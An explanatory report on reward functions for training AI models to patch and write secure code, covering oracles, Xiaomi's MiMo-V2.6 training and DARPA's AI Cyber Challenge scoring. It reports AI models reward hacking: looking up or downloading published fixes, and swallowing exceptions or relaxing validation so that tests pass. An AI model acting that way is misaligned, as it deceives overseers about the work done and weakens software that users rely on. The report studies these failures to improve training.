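# Reward environments for defensive cybersecurity: patching and secure coding

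## How security work is rewarded, and why fixing is harder to check than breaking

A reward environment is a setting in which an AI model practises a skill and a program scores the result. It consists of a task, a sandbox in which the model can read, change and run code, and a scoring rule. In defensive cybersecurity, the task is to repair a security flaw in existing software or to write new software that has none. There is plenty of this work to do. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database tracked around 40,000 flaws in 2024. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google Project Zero figure that software vendors took 52 days on average to fix a flaw in 2021.

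Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, so the scoring rule largely determines what a model learns. A fair rule is easy to write for attack, because a break-in either works or does not, but much harder to write for defence, because the two tasks differ in their logic.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that a threat source could exploit or trigger, according to the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An exploit is an input, such as a file, a network message or a line of text, that uses the weakness to make the program leak data, run an attacker's commands or crash. A patch is a change that a developer makes to the source code to remove the weakness.

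*SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a candidate patch, which nobody has checked, from a plausible patch, which has passed some security check but may still leave the flaw in place. A patch can also cause a regression, which means it breaks a function that worked before. Human developers make both mistakes. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to close the hole fully and 5% opening a new one.

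### Learning from a score

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier methods used a second model, trained on human preferences, to score a model's answers. RLVR replaces the second model with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Such a check is usually called an oracle, and one complete attempt at a task is called an episode.

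The update works by comparison within a group. In the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model attempts the same task G times and collects the rewards r₁ to r_G. Attempt i then receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An attempt that scores above the group's average has a positive advantage, and the update makes its steps more probable. The reverse holds for an attempt below the average. When the score arrives only at the end, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, so a good step in a failed attempt also becomes less probable. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting far from a reference model keep training stable. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question.

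Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one repair, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) similarly warns that when most attempts in a group score alike, the group's contribution to the update shrinks towards zero, however many of the answers were wrong.

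Now suppose that two of the six failed attempts had silenced the crash without repairing the flaw, and that the oracle passes them. Four of eight now pass, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and every pass gets +1. The two bad patches get the same push as the two good ones, whose push has shrunk by about two fifths. A wrong answer that the oracle passes is a false accept. A model that learns to collect false accepts is reward hacking, that is, earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. A false reject, a right answer that the oracle fails, also does damage, because it pushes the model away from a sound repair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore seems too generous in describing false accepts as the only way RLVR can fail.

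### Making a flaw show itself

A security oracle needs a way to expose a flaw. This is usually a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input or test that exposes the flaw when the program runs. Many papers call it a proof of concept (PoC). *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes the standard repair task, which provides the vulnerable version of the project, a build script, and a PoV. The oracle accepts a patch if the project still builds and the PoV no longer triggers the flaw. Some benchmarks also run the project's own tests.

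Running the program is often not enough to reveal a memory error, since software that reads a few bytes too far may keep running normally. A sanitizer is instrumentation, added when the program is built, that stops the program and reports the error as soon as the program misuses memory. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, which is widely used for C and C++, catches reads and writes outside a block of memory, use of memory after the program has released it, and several related errors. It typically halves the program's speed.

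PoVs mostly come from fuzzing, running a program on many varied inputs until one makes it fail. According to CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), fuzzing is among the most effective ways to find flaws, but each run needs many hours of preparation. Google has offered fuzzing as a free, continuous service to open-source projects since 2016. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page reports that by May 2025 the service had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects.

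OSS-Fuzz records are close to ready-made training tasks, and they have become the main source of runnable tasks of this kind. A bug report of the kind reproduced in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) lists the project, the type of crash, the sanitizer that caught it and the range of code changes in which the flaw appeared. It links to an input that triggers the flaw, and later to the changes that fixed it. *CyberForge* (2026), which plants new flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects to train agents, relies on the service because each project comes with a container image, build scripts and sanitizer settings, and so doesn't have to be set up individually.

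Old software, however, becomes hard to build and run. *RELAY* (2026) lists three requirements for a runnable task: the historical project must build, the relevant program must run, and the recorded input must still produce the expected behaviour. When Mei and colleagues tried to rebuild old vulnerable versions from OSS-Fuzz, 63% failed, often because the libraries they depended on had changed. After much engineering work, the team reproduced 6,138 flaws in 311 projects, 81% of those it attempted. It also found wrong data in 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records, and over 300 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed but were still present. A reward that relies on such a record without checking it rewards the wrong result. The collection covers only memory errors in C and C++ that end in a crash. It also lacks functional tests, as *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) points out, so on its own it can show that a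 crash is gone but not that the software still works.

### Some input against no input

An attacker who calls a program P breakable says that *some* input x makes P misbehave. One run with the right x settles the matter. A defender who has patched the program, giving P′, says two things: that *no* input makes P′ misbehave in that way, and that P′ does what it should on *every* legitimate input. In symbols, with L for the legitimate inputs:

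- attack: there is an x such that bad(P, x);
- defence: for all x, not bad(P′, x), and for all x in L, P′(x) = intended(x).

A single run can disprove a defender's claim that code is secure, but testing can prove the claim only by covering every possible input, and there are almost always too many to try. There are 256ⁿ different files of n bytes, or about 10²⁴ files of only ten bytes.

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes flaws that fuzzers missed. In one example, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times, covering every line, and found nothing, yet the function divides by zero whenever a field controlled by the sender of a request equals 4,312. Another flaw, in the library libxml2, needs an input larger than two gigabytes, and one in the PDF library Poppler took twelve hours to trigger, while fuzzers commonly allow each run a few milliseconds. A researcher also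 found 29 new vulnerabilities in the media framework GStreamer after seven years of continuous fuzzing. This last case is weaker evidence of fuzzing's limits, because the fuzzers had reached only about 19% of GStreamer's code, and that neglect explains much of the result.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from programming-language theory to describe oracles that replay inputs as "complete but not sound". Such oracles accept correct patches but also some incorrect ones, because the flaw may remain reachable by a path that no replayed input takes.

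Checking attacks has its difficulties too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) notes that large C and C++ projects contain dozens of reachable crashes, so an oracle has to distinguish the intended bug from unrelated ones accurately, consistently and efficiently. Flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check, need their own detector. But these are engineering problems, and once someone solves them, one run is still enough to check an attack.

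### Three targets and the signals available for them

Defensive training can aim for a patch that removes a known flaw without regressions, new code that contains no vulnerabilities, or code that is secure by construction, meaning that a safe language or a proof rules out a whole class of flaws. The patch is the easiest to score because a PoV usually exists, so at least part of the claim can be tested. New code has no known flaw to replay, so the oracle must detect flaws that nobody has described. Code that is secure by construction avoids this search, provided that someone has written a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do.

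Two kinds of signal come from running the program. One is replaying the exploit, with or without variants from fuzzing, and the other is running the project's own tests. The remaining four don't require running the program. A similarity score measures how closely a patch resembles the developers' patch. Static analysis searches the source code for dangerous patterns. A learned judge uses another model to assess the patch, and a proof checker confirms mathematically that the code meets its specification.

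*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and finds that execution is the dominant reward in ordinary programming tasks and the primary signal for general program repair. Execution signals are "often unavailable or weak" for vulnerability detection and repair, so rewards there are mostly based on similarity to a reference and how well a model ranks suspicious lines, with learned judges in some recent systems.

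Gaps in the data explain a good part of this. Masud and colleagues name Big-Vul, Devign and CVEFixes as the usual datasets for vulnerability work. Big-Vul holds 3,754 flaws and CVEFixes 5,495, but Mei and colleagues' comparison shows that neither supplies inputs that trigger the flaws or a way to rebuild the software. They also cite a manual check that found only 25% of Big-Vul's labels and 51.7% of CVEFixes' correct. Reproducing flaws by hand is slow. One earlier team spent over 3,600 hours on 368 reported flaws, or nearly ten hours each. Hu and colleagues add that someone repairing an ordinary bug often starts with passing and failing tests that developers wrote, whereas someone repairing a vulnerability often has a single exploit, which is difficult to turn into such tests.

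Trainers who can't run the patched code combine other signals. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) identifies the lack of a reliable reward as a basic obstacle and rewards closeness in meaning to the reference patch. *SynthFix* (2026) adds up several partial scores. One depends on whether the code parses, another on a scan that starts at 100 points and subtracts some for each dangerous pattern, and another on whether the patch adds things that repairs tend to contain, such as guards and bounds checks. The total takes little compute and is the same every time, but it measures how much a patch looks like a fix. Masud and colleagues advise against sums that let such proxies make up for a failed run, and recommend using execution as a gate wherever it is available. The cases that Mei and colleagues rebuilt make that possible for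 memory errors, though not for most other kinds of flaw.

### One flaw, three patches

An invented example shows how the signals can disagree. A program reads files that may contain a comment, stored as a two-byte length followed by the text. The program loads the file into a buffer of exactly the file's size, checks that the stated length is at most 1,000, and copies that many bytes without checking how many are left in the buffer. The proof of vulnerability (PoV) is a file that states a comment length of 200 but ends after ten bytes of text, so the program reads 190 bytes past the end of the buffer.

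Patch A adds the missing condition and returns an error if `length > left`, as the developers' own patch does. Patch B returns an error if `length == 200 && left == 10`, which stops the known file but little else. Patch C skips comments altogether.

| Check | A: corrects the length check | B: rejects the known input | C: disables comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the PoV | pass | pass | pass |
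| Replay of variants from fuzzing | pass | fail | pass |
| Project tests that read no comments | pass | pass | pass |
| Project tests that read comments | pass | pass | fail |
| Similarity to the developers' patch | high | fairly high | low |
| Static scan for a copy with no test of the bytes left | pass | pass | pass |
| Learned judge | probably pass | depends on the judge | depends on the judge |
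| Proof that no input causes a read past the buffer | pass | fail | pass |
| Proof of that, and that every valid comment comes back intact | pass | fail | fail |

Replaying the PoV alone cannot distinguish the three patches. The original program reads too far for 500,500 combinations of stated length and bytes left, and patch B handles only one of them. Its text still resembles the correct patch, and a rule like *SynthFix*'s would give it the bonus for an added guard. Patch C is safe but useless, and it passes even a proof of memory safety because the proof covers only what the specification mentions. Separating A from both B and C requires either fuzzed variants and a test that reads comments, or a proof against a fuller specification.

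Real agents produce such patches. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. The compiler used the wrong threshold when deciding whether to pack a function's arguments into an array, and another component later crashed when it read them. The developers corrected the threshold, but the AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped the PoV from working, but a similar operation on arrays still read out of bounds, and some programs that had never crashed still computed with the wrong arguments.

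To measure how common this is, Shen and colleagues built 213 repair tasks and ran 11 agents on them, including the three leading systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in automatically finding and fixing flaws. The best three agents passed more than 97% of tasks when the oracle replayed one PoV. They passed 75 to 82% when it replayed several, and roughly half once it also compared the program's behaviour on harmless inputs. Across all 11 agents, the single-PoV check inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. The team chose flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so an ordinary mix of bugs would probably show a smaller gap. Similarity scores may also reward memorisation. On an older benchmark made from public flaws, a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' historical ones, which suggests that the models had memorised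 some of them.

A lenient oracle also wastes training. If a model passes 97% of the time and its attempts are independent, about 78% of groups of eight contain only passes, so every advantage in those groups is zero. Stricter checks restore some of the variation in reward, but they can still miss differences in quality. Wang and colleagues compared their repair agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 flaws and found no statistically significant difference when they replayed the PoV, ran the project's tests or replayed fuzzed variants. Both agents had passed on 144 of the flaws, and human experts compared those patches blind. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and rated the other 37 pairs equal. If each pair had been attempts in the same training group, the formula would have given both patches the same advantage, and the update could not have favoured the better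 one.

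## Rewarding a model for triggering known bugs: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, trained its MiMo-V2.6 models on attack and repair in the same run. In some tasks, the model had to trigger a known security bug, and in far more it had to repair or extend ordinary software. The tasks shared a model, a training method and a budget, so the run allows a fairly direct comparison of what scoring each kind requires.

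TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) covered the open release in September 2026. Anyone can download the two main models, Pro and Flash, and a small 9-billion-parameter model from the *MiMo-V2.6* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's own account of the training, reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 episodes. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, cybersecurity 4%, and general tool use, design and context following the rest. If every step kept those proportions, it included about 63 security tasks and 1,066 coding tasks.

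### Matching the crash to the bug report

Each security task gives the model a project's source code, a compiled program to run, and a description of one known bug. The model must produce a PoV for that bug. Xiaomi's researchers call this a foundational offensive skill because exploit writing builds on it. Defenders need the skill too, because they must have a PoV before they can replay it against a patch.

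The researchers consider the task well suited to reinforcement learning at scale because OSS-Fuzz holds tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases and a simple rule can score the attempts. They say no other kind of security task can match that supply. Fewer cases are usable, however, because many of the old versions no longer build without repair work. Xiaomi's public release contains about 1,000 such tasks.

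A crash alone doesn't earn the reward, because the model may have hit some other bug. Xiaomi's check therefore takes two facts from the sanitizer's original report. One is the type of flaw, such as an access outside a block of memory. The other is the location of the crash. A sanitizer lists the chain of function calls that led to a crash, and the check uses the entry nearest the crash that belongs to the project itself. For an input x and a target bug b, the reward is:

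$$R(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \operatorname{type}(x)=\operatorname{type}(b)\ \text{and}\ \operatorname{location}(x)=\operatorname{location}(b)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The comparison is plain string matching, so it takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. Xiaomi writes the model's task description from the same report, so the description identifies the type of flaw and the function that the check will look for.

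In the invented program that reads comments, the target would be an out-of-bounds read in the function that copies the comment. A file with any of the 500,500 bad combinations of stated length and bytes left would score 1, and a file that crashed some other function would score 0.

The rule can still give wrong results. It can't distinguish two bugs of the same type in the same function, and a single flaw may cause crashes in different functions depending on the input. The second problem matters less here because the description specifies the function where the crash should occur. Xiaomi gives no error rate for the check.

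The location of a crash is also weak evidence of its cause. In the mruby flaw that Shen and colleagues described, the mistake was in the compiler but the crash occurred in another component. This is harmless when the goal is to trigger the bug, but it would be a serious defect in a reward for repair. If a trainer reversed the rule and accepted any patch that stopped the known input from causing that crash in that place, all three patches to the comment reader would pass, as they do under plain replay. A patch that only moved the crash into another function would also pass.

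### Why Xiaomi rejected two other checks

*CyberGym* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 flaws in 188 projects. To check that an input triggers the intended flaw, its oracle runs the input on builds from before and after the developers' fix, and accepts it if only the earlier build crashes.

Xiaomi's researchers object that this makes the verdict depend on the quality of the fix. If the developers fixed the bug only partly, a correct input may crash both builds, and the oracle will wrongly reject it. Developers also often change unrelated code between the two versions, so an input that triggers a different flaw could crash only the old build, and the oracle would wrongly accept it.

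An input that crashes the fixed build complicates training, but it is valuable to a defender because it may reveal that the fix is incomplete. *CyberGym* lists incomplete patches among the security findings its agents' inputs can reveal. Xiaomi's rule doesn't use the fixed build, which makes the rule steadier and removes the need for a second build, but also means it can't identify inputs that expose an incomplete fix.

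Xiaomi's team also criticises CyberGym's task descriptions, which a language model wrote. The team found that they were often too broad, as in "buffer overflow in libxml2", or wrong. A model could follow that description, trigger a real overflow in libxml2 and still fail the task.

The other rejected option was to let a language model judge each input. Xiaomi found that such a judge gives different verdicts on the same input across runs. Training that compares attempts within a group is sensitive to this inconsistency. If two attempts submit the same input and the judge accepts only one, the update reinforces one and discourages the other for no reason.

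### What happened to the security scores

Xiaomi compared the finished models with its previous one, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, on five security benchmarks. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Skill tested | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Flash | V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | triggering known flaws | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench (Xiaomi's own) | general cybersecurity tasks | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 |
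| SEC Bench Pro | triggering complex flaws from bug reports | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench | progress through the stages of an exploit | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | developing an exploit beyond a crash | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

The models score highest on benchmarks that resemble the reward. Flash and Pro score almost the same on triggering known flaws, but Pro scores about three times as high as Flash on ExploitGym. Causing a specified crash is evidently much easier than turning a flaw into a working attack, and the reward tests only for the crash.

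These gains can't be credited to the 4% of tasks that involved security. The new models also had different earlier training, and after reinforcement learning Xiaomi added a stage that combined the skills of several specialised models. The CyberGym figures come from environments that Xiaomi had corrected with its own method, so they aren't comparable with results on the original benchmark. Models don't have to fix anything in any of the five benchmarks.

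An experiment on the 9-billion-parameter model isolates the effect of the reward better. Xiaomi first trained an existing model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate examples that MiMo had generated. This raised its score on a small version of MiMo Cyber Bench, a test of bug triggering, from 5.7 to 31.3. Reinforcement learning on only the released security tasks then raised the score to 47.0. A separate coding experiment started from the same imitation-trained model, used about 3,000 tasks, and raised the score on the matching coding benchmark from 51.6 to 59.9.

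The security reward thus produced nearly twice the improvement with about a third as many tasks, although a lower starting score leaves more room to improve. Both tests use the same kinds of task as the training, so they show that the model learned those kinds of task but are weaker evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar software.

### Published fixes in the repair tasks

A typical repair task gives the model an old version of a project and a description of a bug. The oracle is a set of tests, some of which must fail before the repair and pass after it. The others must pass both times, to catch regressions. Xiaomi built many of these tasks from changes that developers had proposed on GitHub. Its examples are ordinary bugs in widely used Python projects. A security repair task built from a project's history would have the same structure and the same weakness, which is that the answer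 is already public.

The model learned to look for the published fix. In one task on the plotting library Matplotlib, it downloaded the latest version of the project and read the corrected file. In another, on the testing tool pytest, it installed a newer release and inspected the code. It also read the public discussion of a bug in the web framework Django to find out what the developers had changed. Patches made this way pass every test, including hidden ones, because they copy a correct repair. They are still false accepts because of how the model got them, which no test of the patch can detect.

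Xiaomi had already encountered a simpler form of this problem. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026) reports that official task images for SWE-bench, a popular repair benchmark, still contained later code changes, including the fix. In an experiment, training made another model, Qwen3-32B, read these changes more often. Xiaomi removed them and reported no hacking in its own model. A model could still download the fix, however, and early experiments for MiMo-V2.6 showed a tendency towards hacking.

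Other developers' models do this too. Jain, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, examined runs on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If both figures describe the same tasks, the model had looked up the fix for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could apparently have worked out most of those fixes itself, but in training the reward would still have reinforced looking them up. NIST cites research in which more capable models generally cheated more often on benchmarks deliberately made impossible.

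Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi trained MiMo on examples in which the model recognised such a shortcut, corrected its reasoning and went back to the task. It then deleted later history, build logs, leftover patches and compiled files from the environments, along with caches that could contain the solution. It also cut the containers off from the network and told the model not to retrieve existing fixes.

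Next, a separate "hack agent" searched each environment for remaining ways to cheat. It found many that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training and that the clean-up had missed. The team closed them and reran the agent, repeating the process until it found no successful exploit in any environment. The result is reassuring, but there may still be exploits that this agent didn't find.

Xiaomi therefore kept auditing attempts during training, and a grading model set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, and one of the four copied its fix. Xiaomi's grading method defines an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, so each pass would have an advantage of +0.5 before the correction. Setting the copied attempt's reward to zero lowers the mean to 0.375. The other three passes then get +0.625 and the copied one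 gets −0.375, so the model learns to avoid copying.

Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run. At 25,000 attempts per step, that could still mean up to 500 hacks per step, and the figure includes only those that Xiaomi's own detectors caught. All of the published examples come from repair tasks, but bug-triggering tasks also have public answers, since OSS-Fuzz reports link to the original input.

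### Passing the tests by weakening the code

The most important finding for security is that models trained on test results alone, even when they didn't cheat in this way, increasingly swallowed exceptions and relaxed validation as training pushed them to pass more tests. They also added speculative compatibility code, exposed more functions than the task needed, and changed settings to suit the evaluation. Xiaomi's researchers compared these models with models whose passing patches also received a quality grade, and reviewed the code as a project's maintainers might.

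An exception signals that something has gone wrong, and a program that swallows it keeps running anyway. Validation is the code that rejects malformed or forbidden input. Swallowing exceptions and loosening validation can both turn a failing test into a passing one, because the program then reports fewer errors and rejects less input. But the correct patch to the comment reader is a validation check. A model that learns to loosen checks on ordinary coding tasks is learning a habit it must unlearn to repair security bugs, and ordinary tests will seldom reveal the problem because few of them include hostile input.

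Xiaomi doesn't report how often these habits appeared or whether any of them created an exploitable flaw, so the finding shows the direction of the drift but not its size. The result is what one would expect, because a reward based only on tests doesn't penalize a model for dropping a safeguard that no test checks.

### Grading the patches that pass

The countermeasure in that comparison was an online comparative grader, which *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes in more detail. The grader is a model that examines all attempts at a task together, including the failures, and can read the project's code and run further tests. It ranks the passing patches by how well the approach suits the problem, how precisely the patch implements it, whether the patch changes more than necessary or has unintended effects, and how well it fits the project's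 conventions.

Each passing attempt i receives a quality factor fᵢ, above 0 and at most 1. With P as the set of passing attempts, the method changes their advantages to:

$$A'_i=\lambda f_iA_i,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sum_{j\in P}A_j}{\sum_{j\in P}f_jA_j}$$

The factor λ restores the total advantage that the quality factors removed from the passing patches, so credit moves from worse patches to better ones. For example, if four of eight attempts pass with an advantage of +0.5 each, their total is 2. If two of those patches are clean, with a quality factor of 1, and two swallow an exception, with a factor of 0.5, the total falls to 1.5. λ is then 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33. The clean patches end up at +0.67 and the other two passing patches at +0.33, while the four failures stay at −0.5. In practice, Xiaomi limits λ and then recentres the group on zero.

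Models trained with this grader tended to write smaller, more precise patches that stayed within the request. In a coding-only trial with Flash, grading also kept the attempts from getting longer rapidly, and the pass rate kept improving until step 52. But the formula only reduces the reward for a bad pass. The patch that swallows an exception still has a positive advantage, so the update still favours it over a failure.

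Xiaomi used a different method on a separate set of coding tasks, those with high pass rates. An agent first studies several attempts at a task and writes criteria for a good solution and for good working habits. A grader then scores each new attempt against them. If T is the test result (1 or 0), Q the score for the solution and B the score for working habits, the attempt earns:

$$\text{reward} = T \times Q \times B$$

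A failed test makes the whole product zero, so a high score from the grader can't make up for broken software. Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of gate. It also means that a correct patch gets no reward if the tests wrongly reject it, even if the grader scores it highly.

Multiplication helps when every attempt passes, because the model would learn nothing from plain test rewards. Suppose four of eight passing attempts score 1 on both criteria, and the other four score 0.5 for the solution and 0.8 for behaviour. Their rewards are 1 and 0.4, which are 0.3 above and below the mean of 0.7, so the update discourages the poorer patches even though they passed. That would suit security repair, where so many patches pass a replayed PoV. However, Xiaomi's audit of swallowed exceptions and relaxed validation concerned the online grader, so it provides no evidence on how well the multiplied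 reward prevents them.

Neither method includes security in its general criteria. A grader might well detect a missing bounds check, but it relies on the same kind of model that Xiaomi considered too inconsistent to decide whether an input had triggered a bug. Mistakes matter less here, because the tests already determine which patches pass and the grader only adjusts how much credit each passing patch receives.

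### The price of each reward

Xiaomi scores a triggered bug with one build, one run and a comparison of two strings. The repair and coding tasks needed far more work before training began. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent compared the results with the specification to find tests that were too lax or too strict. Where a reference patch existed, Xiaomi ran the tests eight times to confirm that the results were stable. These checks were in addition to the clean-up and the hack agent. During training, grading accounted for 12.7% of Pro's reinforcement-learning cost, or about $330,000, though Xiaomi doesn't say how much of that was for coding.

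Money and computing power can increase the supply of coding tasks. *CodeMidas* (Luo, 2026) describes a system, used for MiMo-V2.6, in which agents pick out a function of an existing program, write a specification for it, and build tests by running the original code. The system produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. Training the earlier MiMo-V2.5 on these tasks improved its results on all five benchmarks tested. But the tests are based on the assumption that the original program's behaviour is correct, so if the original has a security hole that the tests don't touch, a rewrite with the same hole passes.

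A reward for security repair has to combine the two kinds of work, since OSS-Fuzz supplies the PoV but not the functional tests. *CyberGym-E2E* has 920 tasks that ask agents to find, trigger and patch flaws. The paper describes preparing functional tests at scale, with enough coverage, as a significant challenge. Half of the projects have more than 613,000 lines of code. The project developers' own patches typically change about seven lines in one file, but the largest changes 3,988 lines across 29 files.

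Rewards for attack are therefore easier to build than rewards for defence, at least for memory errors with an OSS-Fuzz record. Xiaomi's public release reflects this, as its security environments contain about 1,000 tasks that cover only triggering bugs. A researcher who wants to train a model to patch those bugs has to build the rest of the reward.

Xiaomi's results can't show whether practice at triggering bugs helps or harms a model's ability to repair them. The main run mixed both kinds of task, and Xiaomi published no version of it without the security tasks. The experiment on the small model separated them, but Xiaomi tested the security-trained version only on triggering bugs.

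## Scoring finding and fixing together: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Xiaomi rewarded a model for triggering security bugs and for repairing ordinary ones, but in separate tasks. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) scored both finding and fixing security flaws under a single rule. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. The rule was meant to rank finished systems rather than train models, but it was effectively a reward function because it gave each system's submissions a score that seven expert teams tried to raise.

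### Seven systems, 143 hours

The fullest account of the contest is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), by Zhang, Park and colleagues, who include organisers and members of finalist teams. Seven of 42 teams advanced from a semifinal in August 2024. In the summer 2025 final, each team's system ran for about 143 hours without human help, on a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

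The organisers sent out 53 tasks, five of them unscored. The other 48 came from 24 open-source projects in C and Java, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. In 16 of these, the system had to search a whole codebase, and in the other 32 it had to look only for flaws that a recent change had introduced or exposed. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems would find real ones.

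The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities, so that no model could have memorised the fix. They also restricted internet access and warned that comparing a task with the public version of the project would probably lead to disqualification. Those measures blocked the shortcut that Xiaomi's model had learned of looking up the published fix. However, a few of the handwritten flaws were backdoors marked by a telltale "flag" string, and a system could repair them by deleting the marked code.

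### The scoring rule

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines four kinds of submission.

| Submission | Content | Points |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | an input that reliably crashes the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | a code change that removes a flaw and keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment | a verdict on whether a static-analysis report describes a real flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
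| Bundle | a claim that a PoV, a patch or a report concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three have ranges because their value falls in a straight line from full points at the start of a task to half at the deadline:

$$\text{value}=\text{full points}\times\left(0.5+\frac{\text{time left}}{2\times\text{total time}}\right)$$

A correct bundle earns half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus up to 3 points for linking them to a report. An incorrect link makes the bundle's value negative. The worst case under the guide's formula is −4, because the points for the report drop to zero when any link is wrong. Zhang and colleagues give it as −7.

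DARPA (2025) stressed that a patch earns three times as much as a PoV. Bundles widen the gap between only finding a vulnerability and also patching it. A PoV submitted promptly earns 2 points on its own. A working patch adds 6 points and the bundle that joins them adds 4, for a total of 12.

The organisers then multiplied the total for each task by an accuracy factor. If r is the share of a system's counted submissions that were accurate, the task score is:

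$$\text{score}=\left[1-(1-r)^4\right]\times(\text{PoVs}+\text{patches}+\text{assessments}+\text{bundles})$$

Zhang and colleagues give the same formula in their scoring appendix, and it reproduces the reductions they quote. At 50% accuracy, the factor is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, a loss of about 6%. At 40%, it is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.8704, a loss of 13%.

A PoV that doesn't reproduce its crash counts against a system's accuracy, as does a patch that doesn't build, fixes no known flaw or duplicates another of the system's patches. Duplicate PoVs don't affect accuracy. Neither do patches that build but fail the functional tests, since developers routinely revise a patch after a failed test run.

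### The price of a wrong patch

Suppose a system has promptly submitted two PoVs and two patches, all correct and worth 16 points in total. It has also written a patch for a possible third flaw, but has no PoV for it. If it submits this patch and the patch is correct, it gains up to 6 points. If the patch is wrong, r falls to 4/5 and the factor to 0.9984, which lowers the score by 0.0256 points to about 15.97.

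Submitting pays on average when the chance p of being right satisfies 6p > 0.0256(1 − p), which means any chance above about 0.4%. Even in the last minute, when the patch is worth only 3 points, the threshold is 0.85%. Further mistakes cost more, but never very much:

| Wrong submissions beside the four right ones | Accuracy r | Score | Cost of the latest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.00 | – |
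| 1 | 80% | 15.97 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 67% | 15.80 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 50% | 15.00 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 40% | 13.93 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 25% | 10.94 | 0.44 |

At the steepest point of this curve, a prompt patch still pays if it has a chance of about 8%.

Each hour of delay takes a quarter of a point off a patch in a 12-hour task, and half a point in the 6-hour tasks built around a recent change. An hour of extra testing in a 12-hour task therefore loses about ten times as many points as a first wrong submission. Because only the last patch for a flaw scores, a system can submit at once, keep testing, and send a replacement if the first version fails.

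Bundles are the only part of the scoring rule with a serious penalty for submitting when unsure. Linking a real PoV to a patch loses up to 1 point if the patch is wrong and gains 4 if it is right. Before the accuracy factor, linking them raises the expected score only when confidence in the patch is above 20%.

The result of Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, seems at first to contradict this arithmetic. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award slides by DARPA programme manager Carney, breaks down the scores. Before the accuracy factor, Theori's submissions earned 227.0 points and those of Trail of Bits, a New York security company, earned 220.0. The factor lowered Theori's score by 16.3 points and Trail of Bits' by 0.6. Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

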